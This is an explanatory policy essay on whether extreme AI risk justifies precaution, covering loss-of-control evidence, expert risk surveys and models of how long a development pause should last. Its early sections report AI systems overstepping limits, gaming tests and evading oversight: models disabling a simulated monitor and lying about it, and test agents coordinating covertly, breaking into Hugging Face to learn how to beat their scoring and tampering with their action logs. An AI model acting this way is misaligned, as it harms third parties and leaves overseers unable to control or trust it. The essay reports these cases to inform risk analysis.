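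Experiments support the second step on a small scale. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI agent whose trainers rewarded it for collecting a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to where it had been. In another experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some disabled a simulated monitoring system and later made false statements about it. Because that instruction encourages such behavior, the result is better evidence of what models can do than of how often they would do it.

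Uuk and colleagues examined 19 such studies, covering eight properties that might contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole property and applied outside the laboratory. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards it but has serious gaps, not that it is improbable. No study gave strong support for any of the properties, and the strongest result was evidence against one of them, situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, report that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. The two findings may be compatible, because a model can spot an artificial test without knowing much about itself.

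The studies covered systems available up to mid-2025. Uuk and colleagues add that better evidence may never exist for the most dangerous properties, because no responsible researcher would let a system actually try to escape. They conclude that regulators should not expect the same standard of proof for every kind of risk. This is reasonable up to a point, but a claim should not get an easier test merely because it is frightening, and regulators can still demand good evidence for the steps that researchers can test safely.

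### The break-in at Hugging Face

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems could not cause a loss of control. For instance, agents failed at long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers they could copy themselves onto. But the assessment relied on evidence from before December 2025, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

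OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access, hacked into Hugging Face for private information and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the groups found the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI did not discover that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public.

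This incident is strong evidence that control can fail. One of the world's leading AI developers had designed the test and separated the agents, yet it could not keep them apart or promptly notice that they had attacked another company. The incident also supports the second step, because nobody had asked the agents to attack a real target.

The incident is much weaker evidence about extinction. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored and how to beat it. Cheating on a test is not the same as seeking power, although the fear of extinction rests on the theory, as Uuk and colleagues explain it, that power helps with almost any goal. The agents were also working on hacking tasks at the time, so the incident does not show that an agent booking flights would do the same. OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it knew about the attack,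 which killed nobody. On the three-degree scale, the incident was a deviation or at most a bounded loss of control.

The fourth step has the least support. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggests that a superintelligent system could trick someone into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, compares making such a virus to building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole. If Larsen answered that a superintelligence would be better at this than any person, it would be hard to imagine what evidence could prove him wrong. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes the same objection to predictions of extinction in general, insisting that scientific claims must be falsifiable.

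Systems that can do AI research or break into other computers with little supervision probably meet the condition. Researchers have seen parts of the first three steps, whereas no one had seen any part of the black hole scenario at the Large Hadron Collider. A chatbot that lacks these abilities and has no access to outside systems does not meet the condition.

### What the probabilities are worth

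The research group AI Impacts carried out its latest large survey of AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. About a tenth of the people it contacted replied. For the question on extinction, the median of 1,489 answers was 10% and the mean was 18%, according to Smartmania. In the 2023 survey, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The 2023 question asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the wording stays almost the same from one survey to the next.

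The mean is well above the median because some respondents gave very high answers. If the less worried half averaged between 0 and 10%, the more worried half must have averaged between 26% and 36%. The low response rate could also distort the result. Half of those who answered put the risk at 10% or more, but if such people were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, only a third of all the researchers contacted would hold that view, which would still be a remarkable share. The respondents also answered more than a year and a half before the break-in at Hugging Face. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but that is a view about policy, and people with very different estimates of the risk can share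 it.

Individual estimates vary even more. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% without specifying a time frame, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, an earlier forecasting exercise, the middle 90% of non-zero estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

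Some of these people are answering different questions. Extinction within ten years is less likely than extinction or disempowerment at any time, and an estimate that assumes no regulation is a poor guide to the risk under regulation. The wording of a question also affects the answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers' median date for human-level AI moved by more than 69 years when they were asked about automating all labour instead of matching people at most professions.

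But much of the disagreement is real. Bengio and colleagues trace it to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will behave and where people will use them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which collects forecasts of AI progress, found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Forecasters cannot build a track record on extinction and learn from their mistakes, as they can when predicting next year's electricity use.

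Surveys can also combine harms that the exception should separate. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes a report from the MIT AI Risk Initiative in which more than 270 experts estimated a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years without more safeguards. They counted any event that caused more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. Society can recover from a loss of $100 billion, so the estimate is weak evidence about the kind of harm the exception is for.

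Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that analysts cannot even list all the events to which they would need to assign probabilities. They propose adapting a method from insurance. American insurers must estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta. For AI, one team would write detailed catastrophe scenarios, and underwriters working separately would estimate how likely and how costly each one was. Explaining how a disaster would unfold might weaken a vague fear or reveal an overlooked danger. The underwriters would still be guessing about events without precedent, but other people could examine each step of their reasoning.

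Governments can also plan without probabilities. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, note that Britain's national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away or less likely than one in 100,000 a year. They propose asking which government powers and skills would help across many AI crises. In a small pilot, most of the decision rules tested, including some that considered only the worst scenarios, ranked much the same measures highest. The pilot covered only 13 of 65 possible measures, so the ranking means little. But a regulator who found such agreement would not need the exception to justify those measures.

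For highly burdensome measures, the probabilities do matter. Suppose a restriction on frontier AI causes 10 million deaths, about a sixth of the world's annual total, by delaying new treatments. If it halves the risk of extinction, then even counting only the 8 billion people now alive, it prevents more deaths than it causes whenever that risk is above 0.25%. If it removes only a twentieth of the risk, the threshold is 2.5%. Someone who puts the risk at 10% would favour the restriction in both cases, someone at 1% only in the first, and someone at one in a million in neither. Credible estimates therefore support different decisions, as the exception requires. The result also depends on how much the restriction would reduce the risk, which these surveys did not measure.

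### Whether restraint is safer

Some precautions clearly make a catastrophe less likely. Chan and colleagues suggest testing certain systems on networks with no outside connection, having independent evaluators examine a system before its developer uses it internally, and limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period. If isolated testing turns out to be unnecessary, the worst outcome is that the developer has lost a tolerable amount of time and money.

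It is harder to say whether a general ban would be safer. If one country stopped, developers elsewhere might continue with less care. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that a spokesman for China's foreign ministry accused American companies of "fearmongering" when Amodei called for a slower pace in September. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest technical lead into a decisive military one, and that rivals who expected this might attack first. They also worry that a government with the power to slow research could use that power against every company except a favoured one.

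These dangers of restraint have to meet the same standard of evidence as the dangers of AI. Competition between states is easy to observe, but the claim that a ban would lead to war depends on several uncertain steps, as does the claim that AI would cause extinction. A ban is most likely to be the safer option if the main AI powers agree to it and can check that the others comply. Researchers are still developing the tools for checking compliance.

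### Cures and defences forgone

The hardest condition to judge is whether people can forgo the gains. Chan and colleagues write that an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. The condition allows restraint if people could still have the benefits later. That may be true of a society, but not of a patient who will die next year. Someone who reads about future cures for her own disease could reasonably object to having her life counted as a modest gain.

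A defender of restraint can correctly reply that human extinction would be a larger loss, since it would also end all medical research. But the cures lost to restraint would still matter, and whether restraint is justified depends on how much it reduces the risk of extinction, as in the example of the 10 million lives.

A better reply is that restricting the most advanced models need not delay most of the benefits. Doctors and scientists already use existing systems, and many people have yet to benefit from them. According to Bengio and colleagues, more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, replied to Amodei that companies also need to spread AI's benefits more widely. He did not offer this as a reason to restrict new models, but it shows that gains can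 come from wider use as well as from more advanced models. Developers could also continue to build specialised medical models that cannot hack or do AI research.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval take time. A drug that AI designs in a day may still need years of trials, so delaying frontier AI by a year could deprive patients of less than a year of new cures. But the same obstacles would slow an AI system trying to build a weapon. Anyone who cites them to lower their estimate of either the medical benefits or the danger should therefore lower both.

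AI may also protect people from other catastrophes, such as pandemics. Chan and colleagues think it could help design both vaccines and viruses, but a virus spreads by itself, while a vaccine has to be manufactured and given to each person. So it is unclear whether restraint would raise or lower the risk from pandemics. Defenders may be able to keep up in cybersecurity, because both sides work with software. A restriction that kept new models from defenders while attackers used stolen or foreign ones could do more harm than good.

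The condition is therefore easy to meet for requirements that make dangerous research safer without stopping it, but much harder to meet for a long halt to all advanced AI, because a halt could mean failing to save many people who can't be saved later.

### Adding up small risks

Each developer may honestly judge the risk from its own model to be small. Suppose five companies each release four models a year, and each model has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 2% a year and 18% over ten years. The true figure could be lower, because models built with similar methods do not carry independent risks, but someone has to calculate the combined risk. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated their safety frameworks in 2025, and Mengesha and colleagues find that the danger thresholds differ substantially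 between developers. A regulator who applied the exception would need one limit for all of them.

### Three positions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue for a worldwide ban on building superhuman AI. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that developers train AI systems without understanding them, so the systems will end up with goals that nobody chose. Humanity would have no second chance if a superhuman system turned against it. Soares told Scripps News that he considers extinction the most likely outcome. If he is right, a ban can be justified without the exception, because ordinary weighing would forbid building something that will probably kill everyone. Readers who are less certain have to rely on the exception to justify a ban. Their case is weakened by the thin evidence for the fourth step and by doubt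 about whether a ban could be enforced safely.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take nearly the opposite view in their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt new tools slowly. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that nobody knows whether the risk is above zero. They agree that the probabilities are unreliable, but see that as a reason to avoid drastic restrictions. They argue that such restrictions would concentrate AI in a few hands and make society more fragile if AI proved to be a normal technology. They would rather invest in resilience, for example by securing computer systems and preparing for misuse. Both contributed to the 2026 safety report.

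Resilience helps against many dangers, whatever their probability, but it works less well when there may be nobody left to recover. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 government measures they rated, so a gap in any one could make the response fail. Biological scenarios required far fewer. These are rough ratings by a small team, but they suggest that resilience alone may be a poor defence against a strict loss of control.

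Others, such as AEI, would regulate only specific uses of AI. That works well for a program that screens job applicants, since a regulator can observe the harm and weigh it against the benefits. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, so a rule about medical or financial uses would not have covered them.

The table compares the three positions. Where their supporters have not addressed a condition directly, it gives the answer that their argument implies.

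| Condition | Ban superhuman AI | Build resilience | Regulate specific uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery from the harm | Accept | Accept for extinction, but doubt that AI would cause it | Reject for most uses |
| Evidence that it could happen | Accept | Reject for catastrophic misalignment | Accept only where a use and its harm can be named |
| Unreliable probabilities | Reject, because extinction is likely | Accept, but infer that drastic restrictions are unwise | Accept, but infer that general rules are unwise |
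| A safer alternative | A worldwide ban | Stronger defences, not a ban | Rules for each use |
| Gains that people can forgo | Accept | Reject for broad restrictions | Reject for broad restrictions |

### Which systems and which stages

AI as a whole meets only some of the conditions, so a regulator should apply the exception to particular systems at particular stages. The case is strongest for a developer's own testing and use of agents that can break into computers or carry out AI research with little supervision. Part of the feared sequence has already happened in that setting, and a regulator could require isolated networks and outside supervision without withholding any existing product from the public. If a developer couldn't meet those requirements, the regulator could stop the work until it did.

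The case for special precaution is also strong when a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights and tests cannot rule out that the model would help someone cause mass deaths. Publication is permanent, and the developer can instead offer many of the model's benefits through its own servers, where it can monitor use and withdraw the model. For a weaker model, or one whose dangerous abilities are already freely available, holding back the weights would protect hardly anyone.

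A hosted chatbot, a medical imaging program and a recruitment tool fall outside the exception, even if they need strict rules for other reasons. The exception also does not cover a general halt to advanced AI, unless supporters can show that the halt would reduce total risk without causing more deaths than people could reasonably accept.

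## How long a pause in AI development should last

Whether a general halt to advanced AI would lead to too many deaths depends largely on how long it lasts. A three-month halt would delay few cures, but many patients now waiting for cures would die before a thirty-year halt ended. The benefits also depend on length, because safety researchers can do only so much in three months and may run out of useful work long before thirty years are up. Anyone who proposes a pause therefore needs to justify its length.

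### When to stop waiting

Suppose developers could launch a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at almost everything, whenever they chose. If they launch it today, there is a 30% chance of a catastrophe from which nobody recovers. Safety research lowers that risk steadily, so that after t years it is

p(t) = p₀ × e^(−kt)

where p₀ is today's risk and k is the rate at which research reduces it. With k = 0.2, the risk falls by about 18% a year. But waiting is dangerous too. Call the yearly chance of some other disaster m. The chance of surviving until the launch and then surviving the launch itself is

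e^(−mt) × (1 − p(t)).

Waiting longer makes the first factor smaller and the second larger. The developers should wait as long as safety work raises the chance of a successful launch faster, in proportion, than the background danger uses it up. The two rates are equal when kp/(1 − p) = m, which gives a simple rule: launch when the risk has fallen to

p = m/(k + m).

If the risk is already below this level, they should launch at once.

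It is hard to decide which disasters to count in m. A person with forty years left to live has, on average, a 2.5% chance of dying in any one year. If m is 2.5%, the developers should launch when the risk falls to 11%, after about 5 years. Someone who cares about the survival of civilisation would count only dangers that could end it, such as a nuclear war. If these add up to 0.1% a year, the developers should wait until the risk falls to 0.5%, which takes about 20 years.

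| Launch date | Risk at launch | Chance that an average living person survives to enjoy a safe launch | Chance that civilisation does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| After 5 years | 11% | 79% | 89% |
| After 20 years | 0.5% | 60% | 97% |

This arithmetic is illustrative, because nobody knows p₀ or k. But it shows that two people who agree on every fact about AI can still differ by fifteen years on how long to wait, because they disagree about whose loss counts. For the average living person, waiting 20 years is worse than launching immediately. Someone who gave the last two columns equal weight would wait between eight and nine years.

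The best length for a pause also depends on k, the rate of safety progress. On the personal view, waiting is pointless if k is below about 0.06, because people would die faster than researchers could make the launch safer. If k is 1, researchers do most of their work quickly, and the best wait is about two and a half years. The longest wait, about five years, comes at rates in between. If nobody does safety research during a pause, k is zero, and developers who are going to launch eventually gain nothing by waiting.

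### Bostrom's heart patient

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out the personal view in detail. He argues that going without superintelligence is also risky. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and most people now alive will die within a few decades. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether and when to have a risky operation. He prefers this to the comparison with Russian roulette that critics of AI often make, because someone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe.

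His simplest calculation compares launching immediately with never launching. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, and everyone died at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, they would have about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, launching gives an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 when x is below 97%. If AI lengthened remaining life only to 60 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the threshold would be 67%.

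It would be a mistake to quote the 97% as the risk that society should accept, because hardly anyone has to choose between now and never. Once waiting is possible, the bar for launching immediately is far lower. With k = 0.2, it is about 11%, even for someone who cares only about people now alive. Bostrom's own formula for the best waiting time is

t = (1/k) × ln[p₀(m₀ + k)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. With the figures used above, it gives 5.1 years, almost the same as the simpler rule.

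Bostrom tried many combinations of initial risk and rates of safety progress. When the initial risk is low, it is usually best to launch as soon as possible. As the risk rises, the best delay gets longer, but it typically stays below ten years unless the risk is very high and safety work is slow. If the risk is extreme and research hardly reduces it, it is best never to launch.

He then changed the assumptions about what people value. Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, so an extra year must be worth less to someone who already expects many. Allowing for this lengthens the best delay somewhat, as does giving less weight to years in the distant future. But if life after a successful launch would be much better than life now, impatient people have a reason to launch sooner. None of these changes overturned the general pattern.

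The timing of a pause matters as much as its length. Until a system capable of superhuman work exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with safety work, so Bostrom expects weeks or months of rapid safety progress, then about a year of fairly fast progress, and then diminishing returns. On these assumptions, the best plan often includes a pause of a few months to a few years just before deployment. It can even be worth speeding up earlier development to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner.

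In the most realistic version, developers do not know how dangerous their system is. They test it each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a risk of r fails the test with probability r. These tests can distinguish a very dangerous system from a tolerable one, but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. The developers then need a policy of launching early if the system keeps passing and continuing to work on it if it fails, rather than a fixed launch date. This makes a pause valuable for what people learn as well as for what they fix, as in the economists' models of adoption. The policy also requires tests that a clever system cannot recognise as tests, and current models already recognise many of theirs.

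A pause can also go wrong in ways that these calculations leave out. If it comes too early and nothing happens, people may refuse to pause again when it would help. If governments exempt military work, the most dangerous research may move to the least open institutions. Enforcing a pause may require a powerful surveillance system, and a pause meant to be brief may become permanent because officials find a reason each year to delay the launch. For these reasons Bostrom does not recommend any particular policy. He thinks the least troublesome pause is one in which a leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions, since it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He notes that this lead is currently a matter of months.

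### Whose lives and wishes count

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's calculation counts only people now alive. Bostrom became known partly for stressing, as Parfit did, how much would be lost if future generations never lived. On that view, the longer wait in the table, which favours civilisation, is closer to the right answer. Häggström suspects that Bostrom can disown a reckless conclusion as only the result of a calculation while others use it to justify haste.

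Bostrom acknowledges the limitation and leaves the interests of future generations to later work. In an online exchange with critics, he said that he does not hold the narrower view himself but thinks it may be part of a sound one. He also argued that real governments mostly serve people who are already alive, and often only their own citizens. This second reply has some force as a description of politics, but it does not show that a regulator should be indifferent to extinction as long as everyone now alive has a good chance of a long life, a position few governments would say they hold.

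Existing people also care about more than the length and comfort of their own lives. Many want their children to outlive them, or want humanity to continue. Bostrom thinks love between relatives roughly cancels out, because old people want the young to be safe while young people want their parents to be cured. His argument omits Häggström's point about people who do not exist yet. If humanity went extinct, a grandmother who hopes for great-grandchildren would lose something that no number of extra years for her own generation could replace.

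People also disagree about what fairness requires. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a gamble on superintelligence and less time to wait for better odds. Bostrom concludes that if society gives extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice require, the launch should come sooner. But he sets aside how the benefits would be shared. Some of his readers feared that whoever controlled a superintelligence would use it to rule everyone else, and that the poor would face the full danger while getting hardly any of the cures. If they are right, fairness would favor a later launch.

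Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree to the launch first. He does not require everyone's consent, since that would amount to a ban. People who are dying have not consented to a pause either, but a majority that had voted to wait could change its mind the following year, though people would have died in the meantime, whereas nobody could reverse a failed launch.

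The benefits may be the weakest part of the calculation, which treats 1,400 years of life as the normal result of a launch that doesn't kill everyone. Suppose instead that such a launch has only a 1% chance of giving people 1,400 years, and that otherwise they live as long as they do now. The average is then about 54 years, and launching is still better than never launching if the risk of killing everyone is below 25%. So a very small chance of a very long life can justify a one-in-four chance of killing everyone, which is a reason to distrust the method of adding up years. With the degree of risk aversion that Bostrom takes from health economics, the 25% threshold would fall to about 11%.

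Medicine might also cure ageing without superintelligence, and Bostrom agrees that this would change how long a pause should last. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, they could expect about as many deaths from waiting 50 years as from waiting less than 10 years now. Funding research into ageing is therefore a way to reduce the deaths from a long pause, and even people who disagree about AI could support it.

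### Growth against extinction

As Bostrom summarises it, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), by the economist Charles Jones, models a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The planner's choice depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people become richer.

Suppose AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and people initially value a year of life at six times their annual income. Running the AI for another year is worth the risk until they value a year of life at ten times their income, when a 1% chance of losing it exactly offsets a 10% rise in income. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, they reach that point after 40 years, when they are about 55 times richer and have run a total extinction risk of 33%. If extra income loses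 its value faster (a relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), they reach it after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%.

Jones found that the planner would accept a much larger total risk if AI also lowered death rates, which fits with Bostrom's results. People who are comfortable have little reason to risk their lives for a higher income, but they might do so for a cure. The case for a short pause therefore rests mainly on medicine, and a government that wants to hurry for the sake of economic growth can't justify it by citing the people who would die during a longer pause.

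### A ceiling and a deadline

All these calculations assume that someone knows how fast safety research reduces the danger. Gan examines what a regulator can promise without knowing this. One possible promise is a risk ceiling, which limits the chance of catastrophe in any one month. Another is a deadline, which ensures that no level of capability arrives more than a fixed number of months late, so that a rival does not take the lead. The regulator can easily keep either promise alone, but she can keep both only if safety research is productive enough.

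In Gan's model, a company divides its computing power among serving customers, making its AI models more capable, and making them safer. Each month that a powerful model is in use carries some risk, and so does each step up to a more powerful one. Slowing down adds months of use but does not change the risk from the steps. A company that pauses without doing safety research and later carries on as before therefore slightly increases the total risk.

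The numerical example begins with an AI that can fully automate software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. This takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more, for a total of 30. Without further protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving would take 2.9 months with all the company's computing power, so the safety work alone would take at least 17 of the 30 months. If researchers were little more than half as productive as the example assumes, no policy could meet both the deadline and the ceiling.

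Gan proposes that the company first put all its computing power into safety research, and then develop its models at the original speed. Computing power in the example doubles every six months, so a company that starts a year late has four times as much, and can follow the original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It can use some of the rest to continue the safety research.

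Under this policy, the total risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. The 8% assumes that safety research is only just productive enough for the policy to keep both promises. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including everything from the first two. If safety research were as productive as the example's central assumption, seven and a half months of initial research would be enough, and customers would lose about 4%.

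These figures are less precise than they look. The 75%, the 18 months and the productivity of safety research are all based on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. If the risk at full speed were 10%, with everything else in proportion, the final model would be only about four times too dangerous, and researchers would need to halve the danger about twice. The example also assumes that what researchers learn from one model protects people from later, stronger ones. If a superhuman system behaves quite differently from its predecessors, the first year of research may be largely wasted, and Bostrom's late pause would be better.

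The AI Futures Project suggests a ceiling of 1% existential risk per month for each company. A company that stayed at that ceiling for 30 months would run a total risk of 26%, and three such companies with independent risks would run a combined risk of about 60%. In Gan's example the total is much lower because the company stays well below the ceiling most of the time. A monthly ceiling therefore can't replace the limit on total risk that the catastrophe exception requires.

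### Rivals and hidden progress

A company or country that pauses alone can't control what others do. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* reports the writer Scott Alexander's objection that campaigners have most influence over the United States and the companies that care most about safety. If those slow down, someone more reckless may win the race. This risk limits how long a pause can usefully last, even if it doesn't rule one out.

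Suppose a careful developer is six months ahead of a careless one, who would launch with a 40% risk of catastrophe as soon as it caught up. With the earlier figures, the careful developer's own risk falls from 30% to about 27% after six months and to about 25% after a year. A six-month pause carries no risk from the rival. Extending it to a year reduces the overall risk only if the chance that the rival launches first is below about 17%. Gan reports the AI Futures Project's estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. These estimates are also judgments, but they suggest that the United States could risk pausing for some months without China's agreement, though not for the 20 years that someone concerned for civilisation might recommend.

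A longer pause needs an agreement with some way to detect cheating. How hard cheating is to detect depends on what the rule restricts. To enforce a complete halt to training, inspectors have to check that large data centres aren't training models, which is fairly practical because the chips are hard to hide and use a lot of electricity. If the rule sets aside a share of computing power for safety research, inspectors must also judge which research counts as safety research. A risk ceiling aims most directly at the danger but is the hardest rule to enforce, because somebody has to estimate the risk itself, and experts' estimates differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

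Inspectors would also miss some kinds of progress. During a pause, researchers could still improve algorithms with small experiments, and chipmakers could keep producing chips. Bostrom warns that developers who had stockpiled better algorithms and more chips might advance very rapidly once the pause ended, giving society less time to adapt than if there had been no pause. Under Gan's policy, growth in computing power is a benefit, because the company returns to its old pace and uses the surplus for safety. An agreement on how long to pause should therefore also limit how fast developers may go afterwards, because without a limit a year's pause may delay dangerous systems by much less than a year.

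Secret AI development becomes harder to prevent the longer a pause lasts. In the first months, a secret project would need a large data centre, but if algorithms keep improving, a much smaller one may eventually be enough. In the extreme case, Bostrom notes, people could build dangerous models on ordinary consumer hardware, and nobody could enforce the pause. This is an argument for using the early part of a pause well, when the rules are easiest to enforce.

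### What each pause was for

The best-known call for a pause came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all developers to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Developers and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols that would make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The letter did not explain how to tell when the protocols had achieved this. Thousands of people signed it, but no leading developer paused.

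In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that a six-month pause in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. In his view, the models of 2023 could hardly act in the world or deceive anyone, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. In terms of the timing rule, he is claiming that k was close to zero, which is plausible for laboratory research. But governments could have used the six months to recruit inspectors and draft rules. Neither task required a more capable model, and both inspectors and rules were in short supply three years later.

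The AI Futures Project has set out four options for slowing a leading company, three of which let development continue at a reduced rate. The first is a temporary halt to improving the best models, with all computing power going to customers. Nobody learns much when all the freed computing power serves customers, so Gan also considers a version in which it goes to safety research. The second option reserves 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. The third makes companies do AI research with nine-month-old models. The fourth is the monthly risk ceiling.

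OpenAI twice paused some of its work in 2026 after its agents broke into Hugging Face. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning (practice with rewards) that prepares its latest models for release. Its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The company wanted to strengthen its controls first. In September it stopped most work in which its most capable models could use tools, and said that it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the September pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites.

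These pauses had a clearer purpose than the one proposed in 2023 because engineers had a specific failure to fix. But such fixes have limits, as agents got past OpenAI's controls again within a month of the first pause. This suggests that the controls were not ready when training resumed, though it doesn't prove that the first pause was useless. Both times, OpenAI itself judged whether the controls were ready.

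Amodei made a broader proposal in September. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up AI research, and that a more capable swarm of agents like OpenAI's might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for safety work. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists the four kinds he had in mind: fixing weaknesses in monitoring and containment, training models to behave well, finding out what happens inside them, and improving tests. He proposed that companies first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries then agree on standards and limits, and that their governments finally seek an agreement with other governments, including China's.

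Amodei (2026) was more specific on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first and believes that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this, but doesn't say what evidence would change its mind. He wants a law requiring developers to wait before using a much more capable model to build its successor. The wait would be 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend it, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. An expert agency would also set capability thresholds, and regulators could block any model that crossed them without matching improvements in safety.

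Anthropic meanwhile took several smaller steps, which Amodei described as experiments. It postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that the delay is to last at least six weeks and that smaller research projects continue. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, with more than a hundred others to follow. It also promised not to use any new leading model for research into more capable models in the first 14 days after training it.

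| Pause or proposal | What stops | What the time is for | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | Shared safety protocols | At least six months, with no agreed test |
| AI Futures Project's risk ceiling | Work that carries more than a 1% risk per month | Reducing the risk | An outside assessor's estimate |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Part of the training of its latest models | Stronger controls | OpenAI's decision |
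| OpenAI, September 2026 | Most work with tools by its most capable models | Additional safeguards | OpenAI's confidence in them |
| Amodei's proposed law | Use of a much more capable model to build its successor | Safety tests | 60 to 90 days, unless an agency extends it |
| Anthropic's delayed training | Pretraining of its next models | Alignment and security | At least six weeks, then Anthropic's decision |

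Developers decide when three of these six pauses end. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a sceptical software engineer, emphasises that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and nobody outside will see training begin. The post also claims that Anthropic's prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in October, as a measure against theft of its models. If so, part of the November announcement was not new. The embedded evaluators whom Amodei recommends could settle such doubts if they could publish the dates and the reasons for restarting.

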